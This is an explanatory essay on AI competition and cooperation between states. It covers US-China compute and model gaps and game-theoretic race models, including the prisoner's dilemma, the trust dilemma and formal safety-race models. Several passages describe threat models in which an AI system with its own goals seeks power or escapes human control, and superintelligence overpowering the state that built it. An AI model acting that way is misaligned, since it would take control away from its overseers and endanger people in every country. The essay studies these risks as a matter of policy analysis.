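# Competition and Cooperation in International AI Governance

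## What do countries compete for in AI, and what do they share?

International AI governance is the body of rules, agreements and institutions through which countries try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Most of the countries that would have to agree on such rules are also competing to build or obtain the technology. The United States and China develop nearly all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The American government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and China's State Council has ordered the creation of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Yet an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, or an AI system that its operators can no longer stop, would alarm both governments. The central question in international AI governance is how far a shared interest in preventing such events can lead rival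 countries to cooperate.

States want AI for economic growth, since software that does the work of engineers, clerks and researchers raises output. They also want it for military strength, since AI steers drones, analyses intelligence and finds weaknesses in an enemy's networks. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes and argues against the boldest case for competing, which combines these aims. On this argument, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work, would automate most labour. The resulting economic and technological lead would become a military one, giving the leader a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Anyone who believes this has a reason to race, that is, to develop AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of or catch a rival, accepting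 some loss of safety.

Governments want influence over standards and markets as well. A company that builds its products on a foreign model depends on that model's price, licence and technical conventions. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued in a joint report on Chinese models that such a company also takes on the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained the model. In practice, countries compete over compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems), talent, models and customers.

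### Who holds what in late 2026

The American lead is largest in compute. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, uses customs records and Chinese production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP.

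China is short of chips. American export controls legally limit sales of goods such as advanced chips and chipmaking tools, which keeps out much of the best hardware, and domestic production is far from replacing it. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Smuggled chips have made up some of the difference, reaching roughly a third of China's total compute by the end of 2025 according to Epoch AI's median estimate, which has a wide range around it.

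The American lead over China is much smaller in models, and its size depends on the measure. By Epoch AI's index of capabilities, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. A test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave a fairly similar result. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, had overall abilities similar to those of an American model from December 2025.

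The race looks closer when measured in percentages. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, put it at around 3%. Rankings fluctuate. In July the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the Chinese model Kimi K3 third in the world. By early December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth, with 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) points out that the firm had rebuilt its index in late October around harder software, science and reasoning tasks. The same Kimi model had come fourth on the old version.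 Much of the fall therefore came from the new test, though 祁 suspects that the old one had failed to capture a real weakness. The safest single estimate is that Chinese models lag by about half a year, perhaps more on long and difficult work.

American and Chinese AI companies compete for customers in different ways. American companies have spent heavily to build the most advanced models, while Chinese firms, according to the German broadcaster DW, have released dozens of "good enough" open models. Most of these are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained model and run it. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, but use of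 Chinese models is spreading faster than revenue. The House Homeland Security Committee found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as American ones, and it accuses Beijing of subsidising them to create lasting dependence. The committee is making a case for Congress to back an American alternative, but the commercial appeal it describes would explain the models' wide use even if Beijing had no such aim.

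Talent is harder to count than models, investment or publications. In the Stanford figures, the United States has 50 notable models to China's 30 and $285.9 billion of private investment, while China leads in publications. Skilled people still moved between laboratories and countries in 2025, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum took as one sign that no all-out race had begun.

Some smaller states have leverage because they hold parts of the supply chain that neither the United States nor China can easily replace. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. South Korean firms lead in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable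 high-bandwidth memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. A crisis over Taiwan would hurt both the United States and China, but it would hurt China more. Epoch AI rates China 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply.

The remaining countries in the competition are middle powers, which have economic or diplomatic weight but no leading frontier AI industry. Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France, which once ranked high in supercomputing, had only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters by May 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have around 5% of world compute in 2031, compared with 15% for China. Gulf states are using their energy and capital to attract developers. Most middle powers, though, can in practice choose only whose models to rent or download, and they face the risks of systems they neither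 built nor tested.

### The dangers they share

Over several days in late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Terrorists might use AI for more harmful attacks. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon thinks the main threat from AGI comes from individuals and small groups who could use it to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. He worries less about war between the great powers.

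Accidents cross borders because companies and public services in many countries use the same handful of models, so a flaw in one model is present everywhere it runs. Competition makes such flaws more likely. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that AI companies are already cutting corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow from faulty consumer products to catastrophic security failures as the systems become more capable.

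Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three ways military escalation could lead to nuclear danger. Swarms of autonomous weapons might do great damage without crossing a recognised red line, until the victim threatens force to stop them. Better AI-driven intelligence might reveal where an enemy keeps its missiles and submarines, which makes a disarming first strike more tempting and every nuclear power quicker to react to ambiguous signs. Faster military decisions also leave less time to notice an error or use a hotline. Fearon doubts that AI would make a disarming strike feasible, because a defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and cut its systems off from outside networks, and no attacker can rehearse the strike under real conditions. But his colleague Karl Mueller observes that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects its rival to gain such a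 capability may still strike first.

The contributors disagree about whether a faster AI race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period in which neither side knows what the other has, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Her argument depends on openness, which competitors have strong reasons to avoid. Brundage regards the speed itself as the danger.

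Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. The usual argument is that training may produce a system whose goals conflict with human ones, and that such a system might seek power and resources because they are useful for almost any goal. Control could also be lost more slowly, as competing firms and states hand over one decision after another to AI because those that delay fall behind. Experts dispute how likely either scenario is, but either would endanger people in every country, including those where the AI was developed.

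A single government can reduce these dangers at home by testing models before release, guarding laboratories against theft and helping banks and hospitals repair their software, but it cannot govern what foreigners build and publish. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability by only six to seven months, so an ability that one country's companies withhold from the public may soon be free to download from another. Caution at home therefore gives defenders some extra months to prepare. The lag varies from model to model. The British and American testing bodies examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks. Safeguards are also unreliable once a model is downloaded, since, as CAISI notes, users who run an open-weight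 model on their own machines can get round them.

A country that slows its AI development alone may give up its place to a less careful developer. It will also struggle to tell whether its rival has slowed, because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. An inspector who wanted to be sure would have to look deep into another state's military and economic secrets.

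### Zero-sum, positive-sum and mixed motives

A situation is zero-sum if one side's gain is the other's loss, as is nearly the case when two governments bid for the same shipment of chips. It is positive-sum if all parties can gain together, as when two countries both learn of a software flaw in time to repair it. Most dealings between states over AI are mixed-motive, meaning that the parties want some of the same things and compete for others, often in a single transaction. For example, a shared method for testing models might prevent accidents in both countries but also help the weaker one catch up.

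Much then depends on whether a government looks at absolute gains, meaning what it gains itself, or relative gains, meaning how much it gains compared with a rival. If an agreement is worth 5 to one country and 8 to its rival, the first country's government will sign if it looks only at absolute gains. If it fears what the rival might do with the extra 3, it may refuse and forgo its own gain of 5.

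### Two small games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a simple model of the problem. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race, without knowing the other's decision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following payoffs to represent the view of those who favour racing, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

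| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by showing restraint and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 from mutual restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story of two suspects, each of whom does better by betraying the other.

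Mutual racing is the only stable outcome here, or Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. A country that stopped racing alone would see its payoff fall from 2 to 0. Mutual restraint is not stable, because either country could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing while the other held back. A promise of restraint does not help unless something else changes the payoffs.

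Now raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 and leave everything else alone.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B restrains, A now does best to restrain too, since it gets 5 rather than 4. If B races, A still does best to race. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint at 5 each and mutual racing at 2 each. This makes it a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other. Neither country wants to exploit the other any more, but each may still race for fear that the other will.

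Whether restraint is A's better choice depends on p, the probability A assigns to B showing restraint. Restraint is worth 5p to A on average, and racing is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p, so restraint is better when p is above two-thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 3p and racing 2 + 2p, so racing is better whatever the value of p. The exact threshold is only illustrative, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers to show only the order of preference. Their final version lowers the payoff for racing alone to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate, and the payoff for mutual racing to 1, because of the risks. These changes lower the threshold to one-third.

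Concern for relative gains makes cooperation harder. Suppose each government subtracts from its own payoff a fraction k of what its rival receives. In the second game, mutual restraint is then worth 5 − 5k, while racing alone is still worth 4 because the rival gets nothing. Once k exceeds one-fifth, racing is again the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. At k = 1, when a government cares only about the difference between the two scores, the game is zero-sum, so the two governments cannot both gain from cooperating.

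## Is AI development a positive-sum game?

A positive-sum game can still turn out badly for every player. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the two countries get a combined payoff of 6 if both show restraint and 4 in every other outcome, yet both race. Showing that countries could gain together from AI is therefore not enough to show that they will. Each country must also be able to accept its rival's gains.

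### Trade, science and shared disaster

The simplest positive-sum argument is that rival countries can both gain from trade and the spread of technology. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, and one hospital's use of it does not stop another from using it. American firms already benefit from running cheap Chinese open-weight models, and China benefits from the American chips that Washington lets it buy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that the US government has loosened its export controls several times, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

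How widely this argument applies depends on how AI spreads. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers a world in which AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. The first country to develop it would then have no decisive military lead, because others could adopt it in time to keep rough parity. Trade looks much less safe if AI advances in a sudden leap.

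Countries may fail to cooperate even when doing so would produce a large joint gain. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, models the United States and China as players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In the model, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each side sabotages the other.

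Scientific knowledge is easier to share than chips, since a vaccine design helps everyone who reads it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon expects AI to keep solving well-defined problems such as protein folding, sometimes leading almost immediately to a new drug or vaccine. But a discovery in biology may also help someone build a weapon, and a published advance in AI helps a rival catch up.

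Research on keeping AI under control is a better candidate for sharing. Rendall and colleagues argue that every state has a reason to pass on what it learns, because no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. As a precedent, they cite the United States telling the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

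Sarah Kreps suggests that AGI could also benefit all sides by helping governments simulate how an opponent would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid some of the misunderstandings that start wars. She concedes that the openness this requires is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its capabilities to a secretive rival may put itself at a disadvantage.

Even if AI brought no benefits, rivals would share an interest in avoiding disaster. The winner of a race gains nothing if it loses control of the AI it has built. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), the researcher Katja Grace compares the contest to a race for a Trojan horse and argues that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". Rivals can act on this argument without goodwill toward each other, but only if their leaders believe in the danger.

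### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his long essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, AI would be able to do any job that a person can do remotely by about 2027. It would then speed up AI research, leading to superintelligence roughly a year later. Superintelligence would speed up every branch of science and technology, so a short lead in AI could become a long lead in weapons. Aschenbrenner gives the example of the Gulf War of 1991, in which a technologically superior coalition quickly defeated a large Iraqi army.

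He believes that China can compete for this prize and that an authoritarian winner might never lose it. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who might disobey, and obedient machines would remove that check. If defeat means permanent subjection, cheap software and shared medicine cannot make up for it, so pointing to the gains from trade does not rebut his argument.

Aschenbrenner also presents racing as a way to make AI safer. He argues that a country with "a healthy lead" can use part of it to work on alignment, or making AI systems act as their designers intend, while a country only weeks ahead cannot. The United States could then use its stronger position to set the terms of an international safety regime.

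In a 2026 post that appears in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, Hunter Ash argued that a country under nuclear attack can fire back, but a country that has lost the race to superintelligence cannot respond by building its own. On this view, nothing like mutually assured destruction would restrain the winner.

In the American AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The Plan's opening lines, reprinted by Asia Times, state that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. This claim does not depend on superintelligence, and it describes a contest with no fixed end, in which a country that falls behind one year can catch up later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count such a contest as a race to AGI, and remark that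 "there is no GDP race". The Plan's reasoning supports competing hard, but it gives a much weaker reason than Aschenbrenner's to risk catastrophe to be first.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of Aschenbrenner's record since 2024, finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. He expected governments to treat AI as a matter of national survival, but the commercial deals and looser export controls of the past two years do not fit that forecast.

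### When a rival's larger share blocks a deal

Scholars of international relations had a version of this argument long before AI. In the 1980s, neoliberal institutionalists held that the main obstacle to cooperation is cheating, which international institutions can reduce by exposing it. Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that a state may refuse a deal even if nobody will cheat, because the deal would strengthen a partner that might later become an enemy.

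Grieco wrote a state's utility as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. In the earlier deal, worth 5 to one country and 8 to its rival, the first country's utility is 5 − 3k, so it refuses once k exceeds 5/3. Grieco expected k to be high between old adversaries and low between allies. A more even split can solve this problem. If the rival hands over 1.5, each side gains 6.5 and the gap disappears. Inspectors cannot solve it, since the original deal is unwelcome even when both sides keep it.

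Duncan Snidal answered in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the fear of a partner's gains matters most when there are only two states. Suppose countries A and B can make a deal that excludes C and D. If A signs, it falls 3 points behind B but moves 5 points ahead of both C and D, so it would lose ground overall by refusing. Most middle powers are in A's position and have good reason to deal with stronger suppliers. The United States and China are much closer to the two-state case, where Grieco's worry applies most.

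Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) models why a state that wants only absolute gains might still care if its partner gains more: the partner may later use its new strength to attack. The danger depends on how much the partner would lose by fighting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that victory is worth 100 to the rival and that the deal raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60%. If its losses from a war would be 80, the rival would expect to come out behind by attacking, with or without the deal, so the unequal gains are harmless. If its losses would be only 55, the deal turns an expected loss of 5 into an expected gain of 5, and the weaker country should refuse to sign.

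Powell's model implies that the importance of relative gains from AI depends on whether AI could let a country defeat a nuclear-armed rival without heavy losses. If it could, even a modest difference in gains is dangerous. If not, the United States and China can each tolerate a good deal of growth in the other.

### Would the leader dominate?

Fearon thinks that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. He compares great-power conflict before the nuclear age to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which a weaker country that cares more about the stakes can outbid a stronger one by running a greater risk of nuclear war. A country that grew vastly richer through AI would still be unable to conquer a nuclear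 rival. He argues that even a perfect missile shield would not change this, since an enemy could smuggle its bombs in or send them by sea.

If Fearon is right, war remains highly destructive and Powell's condition for cooperation holds, at least when national survival is at stake. The condition holds less well in disputes over territory that neither side would risk its cities to keep. Fearon acknowledges that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

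He also doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence whose abilities are assumed to be beyond present understanding. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. The reply is fair, but it also weakens Aschenbrenner's position, because there is little reason to be confident that a technology nobody can describe will defeat nuclear deterrence.

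Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether one country's lead would be large enough for it to dominate its rivals. If AI progress is divided into capability levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would therefore have to get far ahead and stay there, and its rivals could try to prevent this. They could copy some of its progress through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) or steal the model itself. AI companies generally stood at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, where level 5 can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. As a last resort, rivals could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

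The main objection is that AI might enter an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. The gap of about half a year between American and Chinese models is small at ordinary speeds, but it could amount to many capability levels once the loop began. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that progress this fast would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no government would hold the advantage. This risk makes an intelligence explosion a worse gamble for the leading country, though a leader that kept control might still become dominant.

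### From prisoner's dilemma to trust dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions:

1. Building AGI soon is technically feasible.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not has a decisive strategic advantage.
3. National security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country is racing already or is likely to.

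Together these produce the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this discussion. The two philosophers then revise its payoffs in stages. The table shows country A's payoffs.

| Stage of the argument | Both restrain | A races alone | Both race | A restrains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that a lead gives dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
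| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

For the moment they grant all four assumptions and ask what a race would cost. They count a risk as catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm, and they list five:

- An AI system with goals of its own seizes power.
- A person or group uses an obedient AI system to do the same.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from obtaining AGI.
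- One disruption after another weakens societies until they collapse.
- People gradually hand over so much to obedient AI systems that they can no longer take it back.

Alignment research addresses only the danger from systems with their own goals. The five risks rest on different assumptions, so dismissing one doesn't rule out the others. If they were independent and each had a hypothetical 5% chance of coming true, the chance of at least one would be about 23%.

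A race makes all of this worse because some remedies, such as legislation and treaties, cannot be hurried. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Safety tests also lose much of their value, because discovering that a model is dangerous helps little if competition prevents anyone from stopping. This is why mutual racing has a lower payoff in the second row of the table.

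The third row reflects Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about dominance. In the last row, mutual restraint has a higher payoff because cooperation could bring common safety rules and joint research and might make war less likely. That higher payoff makes the game a trust dilemma.

Adding the catastrophic risks does not change the game, since only the order of these numbers matters. Racing alone still ranks above mutual restraint, so both countries still race, but they end up worse off. Doubting that the winner would gain dominance produces a borderline case. If B restrains, A now gets 3 either way, but if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it is never the worse choice, so a cautious government would probably still race.

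The higher value of cooperation finally gives A a positive reason to hold back. That value depends on agreements that countries can check and enforce, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not estimate how likely governments are to reach them. Someone who thinks AI agreements are unworkable could accept every risk the two authors list and still conclude that A is in the borderline case, with no positive reason to hold back.

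They note that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, which would strengthen their conclusion. If mutual racing were worth less than 0 in their final table, A would do better to exercise restraint regardless of what B did. They leave this possibility aside and take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

Deterrence might also reduce the reward for racing alone. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states threaten to sabotage any project aimed at superintelligence, by hacking if possible and by striking data centres if necessary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about the proposal. It might buy time for safety work, but if data centres became too secure to hack, states could carry out the threat only with missiles, and a mistaken belief about what a rival was training could start a war.

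### Do the reasons for racing defeat themselves?

Katzke and Futerman derive the trust dilemma more directly, using only assumptions that advocates of racing already accept. They assume that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and mainly concerned with their own survival. They argue that a state acting on these beliefs would face three dangers in turn.

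A US race to build superintelligence before China risks war, because a rival that sees its defeat coming has reason to attack before the project is finished. Secrecy does not remove this risk. If spies can get into the project, the rival keeps pace by stealing the results, and if they cannot, it may turn to force. The race also risks loss of control. A system able to overpower the armies of great powers would be equally dangerous to the country that built it, and there would be little time to develop safeguards, since only very rapid progress could produce such an advantage. Even a controlled superintelligence would concentrate power at home. The company or agency in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China, which would make a coup much easier.

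Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint to victory. Their illustrative payoffs, read in the order their argument requires, are 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 each for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind. Because mutual restraint is worth so much more than the other outcomes, on these numbers a government does better on average by holding back if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so verification could be far from perfect.

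The conclusion does not follow for a leader who expects to win safely. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not, which they regard as equally bad. Building is then the smaller risk. An agreement that brought the Chinese risk below 10% would reverse the decision, but leaders who put their own risk of losing control at 1% would demand near certainty that China would not build one.

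Treating defeat as no better than annihilation has a precedent in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the slogan and fear that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

The assumption that states mainly seek survival may also be wrong. Trump's language in the Action Plan suggests that the US government might want dominance for its own sake. A government with that goal may value winning alone more than mutual restraint, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Rendall and colleagues also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely but leads governments to underrate the danger of losing control.

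Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful about the risk of war than Katzke and Futerman are. They find it hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless work in a data centre. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

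Their criticism of Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" is more persuasive. His plan works only if China does not attack before the United States has finished, and if Washington can then coerce or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It also relies on the winner to use its lead to work on safety, and they argue that the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety. Katzke and Futerman's analysis adds another difficulty. China would have the least reason to attack if it thought it could win the race, but the race would then be so close that the United States had no lead to use.

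It is also uncertain whether China is racing in this sense. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the claim that China is racing to superintelligence comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". Public behaviour is weak evidence, however, because a government with a secret programme would try to look as if it were not racing. If China is not yet racing, an American decision to race could give it a reason to start.

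## When does restraint serve a country's own interest?

The games above start from assumed payoffs. Formal race models derive the payoffs from quantities such as the gap between the rivals, the reward for winning and the harm a disaster would do. They can therefore show how large a danger must be before a self-interested government is better off holding back. Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so the numbers below illustrate the reasoning and cannot predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

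### Cutting corners to win

Most later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's AI works. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

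Suppose neither of two competing teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, where µ is the importance of skill relative to cutting corners. Each extra win is worth s × enmity, where enmity is how much the teams dislike each other. Lowering s also adds a risk of ε in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s = µ/(2 × enmity), up to the maximum of 1, so teams are more careful when skill matters more and less careful when they dislike each other more. With µ at 0.5, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety level from 0.25 to 0.5.

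In the model, knowing more can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the probability of disaster is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, so a team taking risks wins only if its rival is weak too. When each team knows both capabilities, a leader with a rival close behind takes risks however capable it is. Sharing this information can reduce the danger when teams are less hostile. With µ and enmity both at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when each knows both.

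The model does not include agreements, and a disaster in it is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield discussed cooperation between AI developers without a formal model in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In the two-country games above, restraint becomes more attractive when a country trusts its rival more, gains more from mutual restraint, loses less by holding back alone, or expects less from racing, whether or not the rival races too. A greater danger of catastrophe makes racing less attractive, but it also makes holding back alone worse, since the rival may cause the catastrophe anyway, so whether it favors restraint overall has to be calculated.

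### When losing control is worse than losing the race

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work it out for two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Four quantities determine the result:

- The capability gap, ∆, is the leader's head start, with 0 meaning parity.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when it does not matter who wins, to 1, when the loser gets nothing.
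- The cost of catastrophe, C, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. At C = 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Uncertainty, σ, is the part that luck plays in deciding the winner.

A state that pauses has a safety level s of 1. A state that races has an s of 0.85, so its victory brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave outcomes this bad at least a 10% chance. If s is a state's own safety level and s′ is its rival's, then:

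Expected payoff = P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−∆/σ)), where ∆ is the gap between them. With σ at 0.1, that is 50% at parity, 73% at a gap of 0.1 and 88% at a gap of 0.2. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ), or about 4.5, which raises its chance at parity from 50% to 82%.

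Now set W = 1 and C = 2 at parity. If state A races alone, it wins 82% of the time, and each win is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55, so its expected payoff is 0.45. If it pauses alone, it has an 18% chance of a safe win and an 82% chance of a rival's risky win, which costs it 0.30 on average. These are A's payoffs for all four combinations:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50 | −0.06 |
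| **A races** | 0.45 | 0.125 |

This is a fragile trust dilemma. A gains only 0.05 from pausing if B pauses too, but loses 0.19 if B races, so A should pause only if it thinks B is at least 79% likely to do the same.

Setting the payoffs of pausing and racing equal and solving for C shows how bad a catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause. If q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, a state should:

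- pause alongside a pausing rival if C is at least (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1;
- pause even if the rival races if C is at least (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

At parity, q is 0.5 and the thresholds are about 1.59 and 8.86. When there is a gap, q is larger for the laggard than for the leader, so there are four thresholds.

| Gap | Leader pauses if laggard pauses | Leader pauses even if laggard races | Laggard pauses if leader pauses | Laggard pauses even if leader races | Result at C = 2 |
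|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.59 | 8.86 | Trust dilemma |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 4.31 | 2.79 | 13.42 | Both race |
| 0.2 | Below 0 | 1.35 | 3.56 | 16.38 | Leader pauses, laggard races |

At a gap of 0.1, the laggard would win only 27% of the time if both paused, but 62% if it raced alone. At C = 2, the laggard finds that gain worth the risk. The leader would pause if the laggard did, but not if the laggard races, so both race. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. At a gap of 0.2, the leader is so likely to win that it pauses even though the laggard still races to try to overtake it. They call this world Subversion. The other two worlds are Trust, which is the trust dilemma, and Safe Harmony, where a mutual pause is the only stable outcome.

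A wider gap between the leader and the laggard can make a mutual pause easier to reach. At C = 4, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable when the countries are level, but only the mutual pause is stable at a gap of 0.2. At that gap, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too.

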